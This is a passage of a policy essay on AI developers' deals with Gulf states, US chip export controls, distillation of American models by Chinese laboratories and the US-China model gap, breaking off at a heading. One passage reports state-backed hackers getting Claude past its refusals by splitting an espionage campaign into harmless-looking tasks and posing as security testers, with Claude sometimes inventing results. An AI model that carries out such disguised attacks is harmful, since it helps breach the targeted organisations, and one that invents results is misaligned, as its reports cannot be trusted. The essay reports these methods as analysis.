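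The ADNOC agreement also includes help with cybersecurity through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue. A Gulf oil company needs this help, since Iran has attacked energy sites in the region before. But cyber tools can be used for attack as well as defence, and the UAE has a poor record with them. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and foreign leaders. One target was Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner whom the UAE has kept in prison since 2017. There is no evidence that OpenAI's products have helped with anything similar, but a developer that talks about democratic AI should explain how it would detect such misuse.

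### Saudi Arabia

The main Saudi counterpart to G42 is Humain, a state-owned AI company chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, and the Commerce Department gave Humain the same chip allowance as G42. Early in 2026 Humain said it had invested $3 billion in xAI. The Saudi state is therefore both xAI's landlord and a shareholder, which gives it two ways to influence the company.

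UA.News reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google have also joined Emirati or Saudi projects. In November 2026, it still described the region's largest data centres as planned.

xAI is the easiest of the developers to acquit of inconsistency, because it has hardly used the defence-of-democracy argument. Nobody can accuse it of breaking a rule it never announced.

### The leaked memo

Anthropic announced something like a rule, but in July 2025 Amodei told his staff that the company would relax it. In a Slack message that WIRED obtained, he wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would enrich "dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that never letting bad people profit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".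 He added that he was "not thrilled about it".

Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, calls this an ethical reversal. That is broadly fair, though Anthropic's earlier position was less consistent than "reversal" suggests. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, then bought about $500 million of the shares, which carried no voting rights.

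In the message, as WIRED published it, Amodei argued that the Gulf had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He distinguished accepting this money from putting large training clusters in the Gulf, which he still opposed because authoritarian governments that controlled part of AI's supply chain could use it to gain military power or leverage over democracies. He wanted purely financial investment, but admitted that the hope of further investment could give the funds some "soft power" over the company.

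Amodei's distinction between money and machines is a good one, and it is a pity he made it in a private message rather than in public. His argument that Anthropic needed the money now looks weaker. Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, its $30 billion round in February 2026 and a later $65 billion round, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Many other investors took part in all three. By the time Anthropic filed to go public, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its listing raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

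With that much unspent, Anthropic could probably have managed without the Gulf's share, though Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $500 billion with six suppliers over a decade, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so it will need a great deal more money. But it now has enough investors to choose from that a lack of alternatives would be a weak justification for another deal with a Gulf fund.

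### Who owns and who decides

MGX is the most important Emirati investor. Mubadala and G42 founded it in 2024, and it has shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. MGX puts its paper gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, who also counts the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and QIA among the company's backers. QIA has invested in xAI as well. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, which took it over in February 2026 and listed in June.)

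Anthropic's listing documents make it very unlikely that any of these funds could control the company. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and strategic partners mostly hold shares with no votes except where the law requires them. On most matters, the founders would outvote the Gulf funds even if every fund bought voting shares and they all voted together.

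The funds don't appear to have board seats either. Shortly before the listing, Spark Capital was the only venture firm known to have one, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026).

The size of each fund's stake is harder to find out. American rules require a company that lists its shares to name holders of more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, but its ownership table can leave out smaller holders. Before the listing, press reports put Anthropic's likely value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. On that basis, a gain of $20 billion suggests that MGX has between 1 and 2 per cent. For comparison, Singapore's state fund GIC had about 1 per cent, for which it had paid more than $4.5 billion.

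Investors can influence a company without having votes, as Amodei admitted. A company that expects to ask a fund for billions has a reason to avoid offending the fund's owner. Suppose Anthropic's researchers found that an Emirati agency was using Claude to track dissidents. No shareholder could stop the company from publishing this, but someone in the finance department might well ask whether publication could wait. The listing weakens this pressure because Anthropic can now raise money from the public.

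The listing also lets anyone who may legally trade on Nasdaq, including Gulf funds, buy Anthropic's ordinary shares, so the company can no longer choose all of its shareholders. A policy on autocratic investors therefore has much less effect than it did in 2025, though Anthropic can still choose where to put its computers and whom to supply.

These investments enrich dictators by large sums, but the money probably makes little difference to them. Abu Dhabi's state funds manage roughly $1.7 trillion, and MGX's gain is a little over 1 per cent of that. The royal family did not need shares in Anthropic to stay in power. On this evidence, the data centres and the models are a greater cause for concern in the Gulf deals than the investment returns.

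### What the deals are supposed to achieve

Supporters say the deals keep the Gulf from building on Chinese technology. G42 is their best example. It used to have shares in Chinese companies and equipment from Huawei, China's main maker of telecoms gear and AI chips. Under American pressure, and evidently in part because it was offered American technology, G42 sold the shares and agreed to remove the equipment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

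The claim that China would have filled the gap if the United States had refused to sell is less certain. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. That is less than half of what the UAE alone hoped to import annually. The argument is stronger over the long term, because Huawei may be able to export more later and a country that has spent $30 billion on one kind of chip won't switch easily. But in 2025 the UAE needed the United States much more than the supporters implied, and Washington could probably have asked for more in return.

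The deals also help pay for American AI. MGX joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in the US Stargate project, which is meant to build up to $500 billion of data centres by 2029. QIA plans to invest $500 billion in the United States over a decade, though not only in AI, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025). If democracies need a lead in AI, a data centre in Texas that Abu Dhabi helped finance adds to that lead and carries fewer dangers than a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

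Amodei's plan for an "entente" of democracies allows for such deals, since he wanted to share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. An autocracy that gives up Huawei technology in exchange for Nvidia chips is doing roughly what he hoped for.

The Gulf's own account is more commercial. Gulf News lists patient capital, energy, land and "fast decision-making". The Gulf also attracts developers partly because its governments don't have to persuade voters. Anthropic warns investors that opposition to data centres has "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions". Residents of an American county can delay a data centre for years, while Abu Dhabi's residents have no comparable way to stop one.

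David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that smuggling would be easy to detect because the chips sit in racks that weigh around two tons and an inspector can count them. He was right about smuggling, but counting racks would not reveal whether a Chinese company was renting time on the chips over the internet. Preventing that requires checks on customers for as long as the data centre runs.

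### Seizure, war and repression

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers non-democratic countries with large data centres less of a danger than either the CCP or democracies. He argues that most of them have no company that builds frontier models, so they could run such models on a large scale but not improve on them, and that most are less repressive than China. He still thinks their governments could expropriate the data centres and use the AI inside for their own ends.

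If the UAE expropriated the site, soldiers would probably occupy it and send the foreign engineers home. The UAE would then control the chips and enough electricity to run them. The model would be harder to seize. If OpenAI has encrypted the parameters and holds the keys in America, the soldiers may get only scrambled files, unless they copied the parameters while the machines were running or had help from an employee. They could instead install an open-weight model, which would give them a weaker but useful system within days. Spare parts and software updates would stop, so the site would slowly decay. The UAE would also lose its American suppliers and perhaps its American protection, which makes expropriation improbable while relations are good.

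Amodei thinks such sites pose little risk unless they are "very large", and accepts that they might help democracies compete with China if democratic companies control them. On balance, he advises caution where the rule of law is weak. He does not define "very large". The 200 megawatts now nearing completion may not worry him, but a 5-gigawatt campus would presumably count. His position on hosting has therefore been fairly consistent since the memo, and OpenAI's project is the sort he was warning about.

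An enemy can also destroy a data centre without seizing it, and developers that present compute as essential to the defence of democracies are putting some of it within range of Iranian drones. Soon after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, according to El Colombiano. An executive of a state AI company said work on Stargate never stopped. CNA's *Abu Dhabi's ADNOC, G42 sign deal with OpenAI* reports that ExxonMobil and Chevron cancelled their executives' trips to the UAE's main oil show in late October 2026 for security reasons.

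The American government, which licenses the chips, is the main check on most of these dangers, but it may not be impartial. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, for $500 million. The firm denied any connection with the chip approvals, and nobody has shown one. Still, the reported deal makes it harder to treat a licence as proof that officials considered only national security.

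None of these checks protects people living in the UAE. Export licences are meant to keep chips from reaching China, and OpenAI's security terms are meant to keep outsiders from reaching its models. An Emirati agency that used a model to look for critics of the government, as Emirati law allowed, might not violate either. OpenAI's general usage policies could forbid this and would then be the only protection, but OpenAI would have to enforce them against a state that is both its host and its shareholder.

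### What "democratic" means here

An Intercept column in QOSHE's *Whose National Security?* (2025) argues that OpenAI leaves democratic AI largely undefined except as American AI. It quotes OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to the White House, under which partner countries would "deploy AI in line with democratic principles set out by the US government". Under this definition, a country qualifies as a suitable partner by agreeing with Washington, even if it doesn't hold elections.

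OpenAI could also use the phrase in a better sense, as a promise that the model itself behaves democratically wherever people use it. If ChatGPT answered a question about Ahmed Mansoor as frankly in Abu Dhabi as in Oslo, that would help Emiratis, who can't read much about him in their newspapers. A model that helped citizens understand their rights might do more for democracy in the Gulf than a boycott. OpenAI would have to commit to equally frank answers in every country and let outsiders test them. Its security statement for partner countries contains no such commitment.

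### Autocracies or adversaries

Opposition to adversaries explains the developers' conduct much better than opposition to autocracy does. Anthropic refuses to serve companies under Chinese control but offers Claude commercially in all three Gulf states, and OpenAI builds with G42. The UAE and Qatar score somewhat above China in the ratings, but no reasonable threshold would count either as a democracy, so a rule against autocracy would cover them too.

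Anthropic is a partial exception. It turned down Saudi money in 2024, Amodei argued against large Gulf training clusters, and under its usage policy the company considers democratic oversight before relaxing a restriction for a government agency. In his January essay, Amodei raises the possibility that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. The essay's stronger claims would apply to Qatar as much as to China, and Qatar's QIA had been an Anthropic shareholder for four months when it was published.

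A company can reasonably treat Qatar differently from China. Qatar cannot build a frontier model, does not threaten Taiwan and is far too small to dominate anyone militarily. A company that wants to prevent a dictatorship from conquering other countries should worry about China first. But these reasons concern power and hostility, and would hold even if Qatar were less free than China, so they don't justify calling the arrangement democratic.

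Anthropic's listing documents also treat China mostly as a matter of relations between states. According to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), they warn that Washington might restrict business with customers linked to China and that Beijing might retaliate. This emphasis is natural in a prospectus, because investors need to know about such rules, but it also fits a policy based on which countries are adversaries.

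A rule against dealing with US adversaries also changes whenever US relations do. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and the UAE cut off relations with Qatar, and Trump accused Qatar of funding terrorism "at a very high level". In October 2025 he signed an order promising to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. Qatar was a closed autocracy on both dates, and its Freedom House score had barely changed. A developer that took its list of acceptable partners from Washington would have had to avoid Qatar in 2017 but could accept its money in 2025.

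## How are adversary states kept out, and what reaches them anyway?

China, unlike Qatar, has remained a US rival. American developers refuse to serve Chinese companies, and the US government limits the chips those companies can buy. The defence-of-democracy argument depends on these barriers working, because if the Chinese army can get much the same capabilities a few months later, supplying democracies first gives them a lead of only those few months.

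### Country blocks

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A developer can enforce such a ban by checking a customer's internet address, phone number and payment card, and closing any account that fails. But these checks only show where a customer appears to be, and a reseller in a permitted country can pass them all.

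Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that open fraudulent accounts on a large scale, both with Anthropic and with cloud companies that offer Claude, and then sell access to them. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from laboratories copying Claude with requests from unrelated customers.

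Armies have their own reason not to use resellers. A Chinese unit that planned an operation through one would be sending its plans to an American server. For secret work, it needs a model it can run on its own machines.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though Claude sometimes invented results. The hackers got around Claude's refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to test security for a legitimate company.

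The account came from Anthropic alone, and some security researchers complained that it gave too little technical detail for others to check. If the account is accurate, Anthropic's monitoring caught the hackers only after some of the break-ins. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, there would have been no monitoring.

### Who owns the customer

Until September 2025 a Chinese company could use Claude through a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic then barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. Anthropic justifies the ban on the grounds that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help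 the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer.

OpenAI cut off developers in China the year before Anthropic restricted sales to Chinese firms, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) isn't quite right to call Anthropic's restriction the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's restriction was new because it considered a customer's owners as well as its location.

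Suppose a software company has its office and all its staff in Singapore. Whether it may use Claude depends on who owns it.

| Owner of the Singapore company | Result |
|---|---|
| A Shenzhen company owns all of it | Barred |
| A Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns all of it | Barred, as indirect ownership |
| A Shenzhen company owns 40%, Singaporean founders own 60% | Allowed, unless the Shenzhen company controls it in some other way |
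| A Chinese citizen owns all of it personally | Unclear, because the 50% test mentions companies and not people |
| An Abu Dhabi state fund owns all of it | Allowed |

Anthropic can enforce the rule only if it knows who owns a company. Ownership records are secret in some places, and a company that expects a refusal can use a local shareholder to conceal its ownership or buy from a reseller. So the rule works best against large, law-abiding companies, which may not be the ones most likely to help the Chinese army. It still has some value, because a big company finds it hard to build a product on accounts it could suddenly lose.

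Amodei says that cutting off CCP-linked firms cost Anthropic "several hundred million dollars". When the company introduced the rule, an executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $5 billion at the time, so the loss would have been noticeable. The company has not published a breakdown or said what period either figure covers. It may have recovered part of the money if some of those customers came back through resellers.

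### The H20 and the H200

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit within them. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. That summer it let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying. In October Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

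In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has between six and seven times the processing performance of the H20 by the measure used in US export rules. Under a rule published in January, officials review licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, checks on buyers, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use.

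By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. That is more than four times as many AI chips as Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had said Huawei could make in 2025. The approvals included 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, four companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

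The approvals are hard to reconcile with the government's warnings about Chinese military AI. BIS says its rule imposes strict security conditions. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) adds that the Pentagon listed three of the four companies only after the approvals, and that a listing doesn't prove military use. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

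Few of the H200 chips seem to have reached mainland China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, called deliveries negligible in July. By then, the main obstacle was that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia nevertheless reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. At an illustrative $25,000 a chip, that would pay for fewer than 100,000, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia sold most of the waiting chips in other quarters or had not yet been paid for them.

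On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, but did not explain why. Three days later Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said no further restrictions on such chips were needed.

### Smuggling

Smugglers buy chips through a company in a permitted country and send them on. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

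Congress is investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting chips. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). On 1 December 2026 he testified to two House committees behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

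The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee says in its account, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), that Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. Both accounts come from politicians, and the committees had not yet released the transcript.

Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them (Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026)). His statement may be true even if many chips reached China, because it concerns what Nvidia believed, and a seller with no duty to find out who uses its chips may not know that they are being diverted. Both companies deny wrongdoing. Senator Elizabeth Warren also asked why the government had allowed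 the sales (Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)).

### Renting the chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips over the internet instead of smuggling them. Export law covered shipping chips, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in South-East Asia on chips they could not legally import.

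A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China. A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number, citing TechCrunch.

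DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. On 750 comparable chips, that would take about five months. The rule therefore leaves enough computing power for work that was close to the frontier two years ago, but not for training today's largest models.

It also has weak points. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share resources or workloads, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A company might therefore stay under it by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. It could hardly train one large model that way, but it could answer customers' questions or run many small experiments. A data-centre owner also has to know who owns its customers, so hidden ownership causes the same problem here as it does for Anthropic.

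Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, and that the rule also covers training a model that the data centre then supplies to a restricted company. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill giving it the power to restrict remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to do so. Congress has not passed the bill, which gives anyone who challenges the rule in court a good argument.

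Rental was probably a much bigger channel than licensed sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no overall loss, because other customers are waiting for the chips. But if Jefferies is even roughly right about the demand, the years of argument over the H20 and H200 were about the smaller channel.

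### Copying the answers

Distillation lets a laboratory benefit from an American model without having the model itself. The laboratory sends the American model thousands of questions, collects the answers and trains its own weaker model to produce similar ones. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. The laboratory can also use the American model to grade the weaker model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI generally forbid customers to distil their models into competing ones.

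Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of this in February 2026 and seven in September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports the September figures.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | — | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
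| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | — | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

It also named Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic had also complained to American senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

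Even the smaller numbers of exchanges could matter. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had greatly improved the reasoning of several small models, some of them versions of Llama, by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its own R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would probably have had a modest effect, whereas MiniMax's 13 million could have helped a great deal. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how many a laboratory used or how much its model improved.

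In July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop its new model, Kimi K3, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia servers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3 was trained on text written by Claude, but Moonshot could have collected some of it from the web.

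Other researchers said the evidence was lacking and pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic introduced Fable 5 only in June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers could have helped with the last stages of K3's training but hardly with all of it.

The accused have mostly denied the charges or stayed silent. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June letter. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims about K3 "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity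 agency issued a joint warning. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique used everywhere, including by American companies, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The ministry is right about the technique, but that doesn't rebut the allegation of fake accounts and disguised customers. Its charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss. American developers trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic also calls distillation attacks "industrial espionage" while asking Congress to clarify that they are illegal, which suggests the law is unclear.

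Outsiders can't settle most of this, because nobody has independently published the server logs or training data. But OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a similar campaign involving more than 15,000 users and traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot. The general accusation is credible because two competitors with different systems describe the same behaviour, though both would gain from restrictions on cheaper Chinese rivals.

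Defences may shift the copying to other developers' models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. In October The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* stresses that no public technical evidence confirms this. If the report is true, one developer's safeguards can protect its own model but not the American lead.

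### What the Chinese military uses

None of these barriers applies to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at Chinese institutions, two of which belong to the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early version of Llama into ChatBIT, a military tool for gathering intelligence and helping with operational decisions. They trained it on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta said this broke its policy and that one outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI. The second point was a fair guess about the future, but it was also an admission that the policy had no practical force, since Meta could not take the model back.

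China's army now has better options at home. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and found a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. These findings give some independent support to Anthropic's claim that the army is buying DeepSeek models. They don't prove its more specific claim that the army has deployed the models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, because a tender shows only what an army wants, and a patent or a manufacturer's demonstration may describe something that doesn't work in the field.

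Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 3,000 of the Chinese army's AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. It found that state-owned defence groups and institutes still led, but that newer private companies and civilian universities also won contracts. This supports one premise of Anthropic's ownership rule, that commercial AI in China can reach the military. It also shows why closing accounts has limited effect, since the army can buy from a Chinese supplier that has already learned what it can from American models.

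If DeepSeek copied Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached the Chinese army in this way. But the tenders date from 2025, before the much larger campaign that Anthropic says DeepSeek ran in July 2026, so they are not evidence that distillation has strengthened China's forces.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to 14. It combines the results of many tests into one index and measures how long a Chinese model takes to match each score that an American model has reached. ChinaTalk gives a similar estimate of six to seven months. Anthropic said in May that American systems were "at least several months" ahead, without giving a method. In July K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests but trailed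 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Insider. These results put K3, the best Chinese model, close behind the American leaders, but a ranking can't be converted directly into a lag in months.

These estimates can err in either direction. The tests cover only released models, so they leave out models that American laboratories use internally or, as with Claude Mythos Preview, supply only to selected partners. A distilled model may do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work, which would make China look closer than it is. But Chinese laboratories may also have better models that they have not released.

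People often confuse the gap between Chinese and American models with the gap between open-weight and closed models, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate included American open-weight models, and Epoch calculated it differently from its average for the gap between Chinese and American models, so subtracting one average from the other would be meaningless.

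Even if China's laboratories fell two years behind, its army could still download any model whose weights Meta or another American company published. To hold a lead, democracies therefore need to restrict open-weight releases as well as chips, unless American developers publish nothing better than the Chinese models already available.

### Does building the frontier help China follow it?

Critics of the American laboratories argue that much of China's progress comes from them. They say a new model shows rivals what is possible, which saves them from spending money on ideas that might not work, and gives them answers to copy. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which says that during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. It also says Alibaba used Claude to develop its training systems and research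 new model designs, which would have helped Alibaba even if it had never trained on Claude's answers.

If ChinaTalk is right that the gap would double without this help, American companies that build better models to stay ahead of China are also greatly helping China stay close behind.

Anthropic answers that China would build such models anyway, and that it would be worse if China built them first. If a Chinese laboratory had built the equivalent of Mythos first, Anthropic argues, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the security flaws. This is a good reason to want defenders to have such a model early, but a weaker reason to sell each new model to the public, because a developer could give it to defenders and delay general access for a few months.

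Restricted release seems to reduce copying. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports Anthropic's claim that the attacks it detected were aimed at its generally available models. But restricting release can't hide that a capability exists, and Chinese laboratories didn't need access to Anthropic's Mythos to conclude that they should build a similar model. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

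### Does denial make China self-sufficient?

Huang and other opponents of strict chip controls argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its money and complaints help Huawei improve. Kessler made a milder version of this argument in January, when he said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem".

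Anthropic replies that Beijing was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. It launched its national chip fund in 2014 and its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. According to one analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. China still lacks the most advanced machines for printing chips and cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory. Anthropic also quotes an executive of a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

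In a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers hit by export controls became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including customers the controls didn't cover. Those customers then had to find other suppliers. The American companies lost about $130 billion in market value, and the researchers found no sign that the trade moved to the United States or its allies. The study supports the first step of Huang's argument but not the last, because it doesn't measure whether Chinese chips improved.

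China's behaviour in 2026 weakens both the argument for selling it American chips and the argument for restricting them. When the United States offered the H200, China held back most of the shipments to protect demand for its own processors. Selling more American chips will hardly stop China from becoming self-sufficient if its government won't let companies depend on them. But earlier American restrictions, including the sudden ban on the H20, gave the government good reason to avoid that dependence, and lifting a ban does not restore trust in the supplier.

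US export controls on chips alone raise demand for Huawei's products, while controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can supply. A policy that is strict on chips and loose on machines would give China a reason to make its own chips and the equipment to do it. Anthropic says gaps in the machine controls are already speeding up China's efforts, and its case for closing those gaps is stronger than its case for chip controls alone.

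Anthropic would also benefit commercially from almost everything it recommends. Fewer chips for China could mean more for American laboratories, which are short of them, and weaker Chinese models would mean less competition from products like K3, which is several times cheaper to use than its American rivals. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, and there is also evidence from outside Anthropic that Chinese developers lack compute. Moonshot suspended new sign-ups within days of releasing K3 because it had run out of computing power.

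## Which allies and which users get the strongest models?

In a restricted release, a developer supplies a model only to organisations it has approved. This keeps the model away from Chinese laboratories, but also from most people in democracies. Anthropic and OpenAI released several of their strongest models this way in 2026, sometimes because the US government told them to. If the purpose is to defend democracies, allied democracies should be among the first to get access, but their priority changed at least four times between April and October.

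### Project Glasswing

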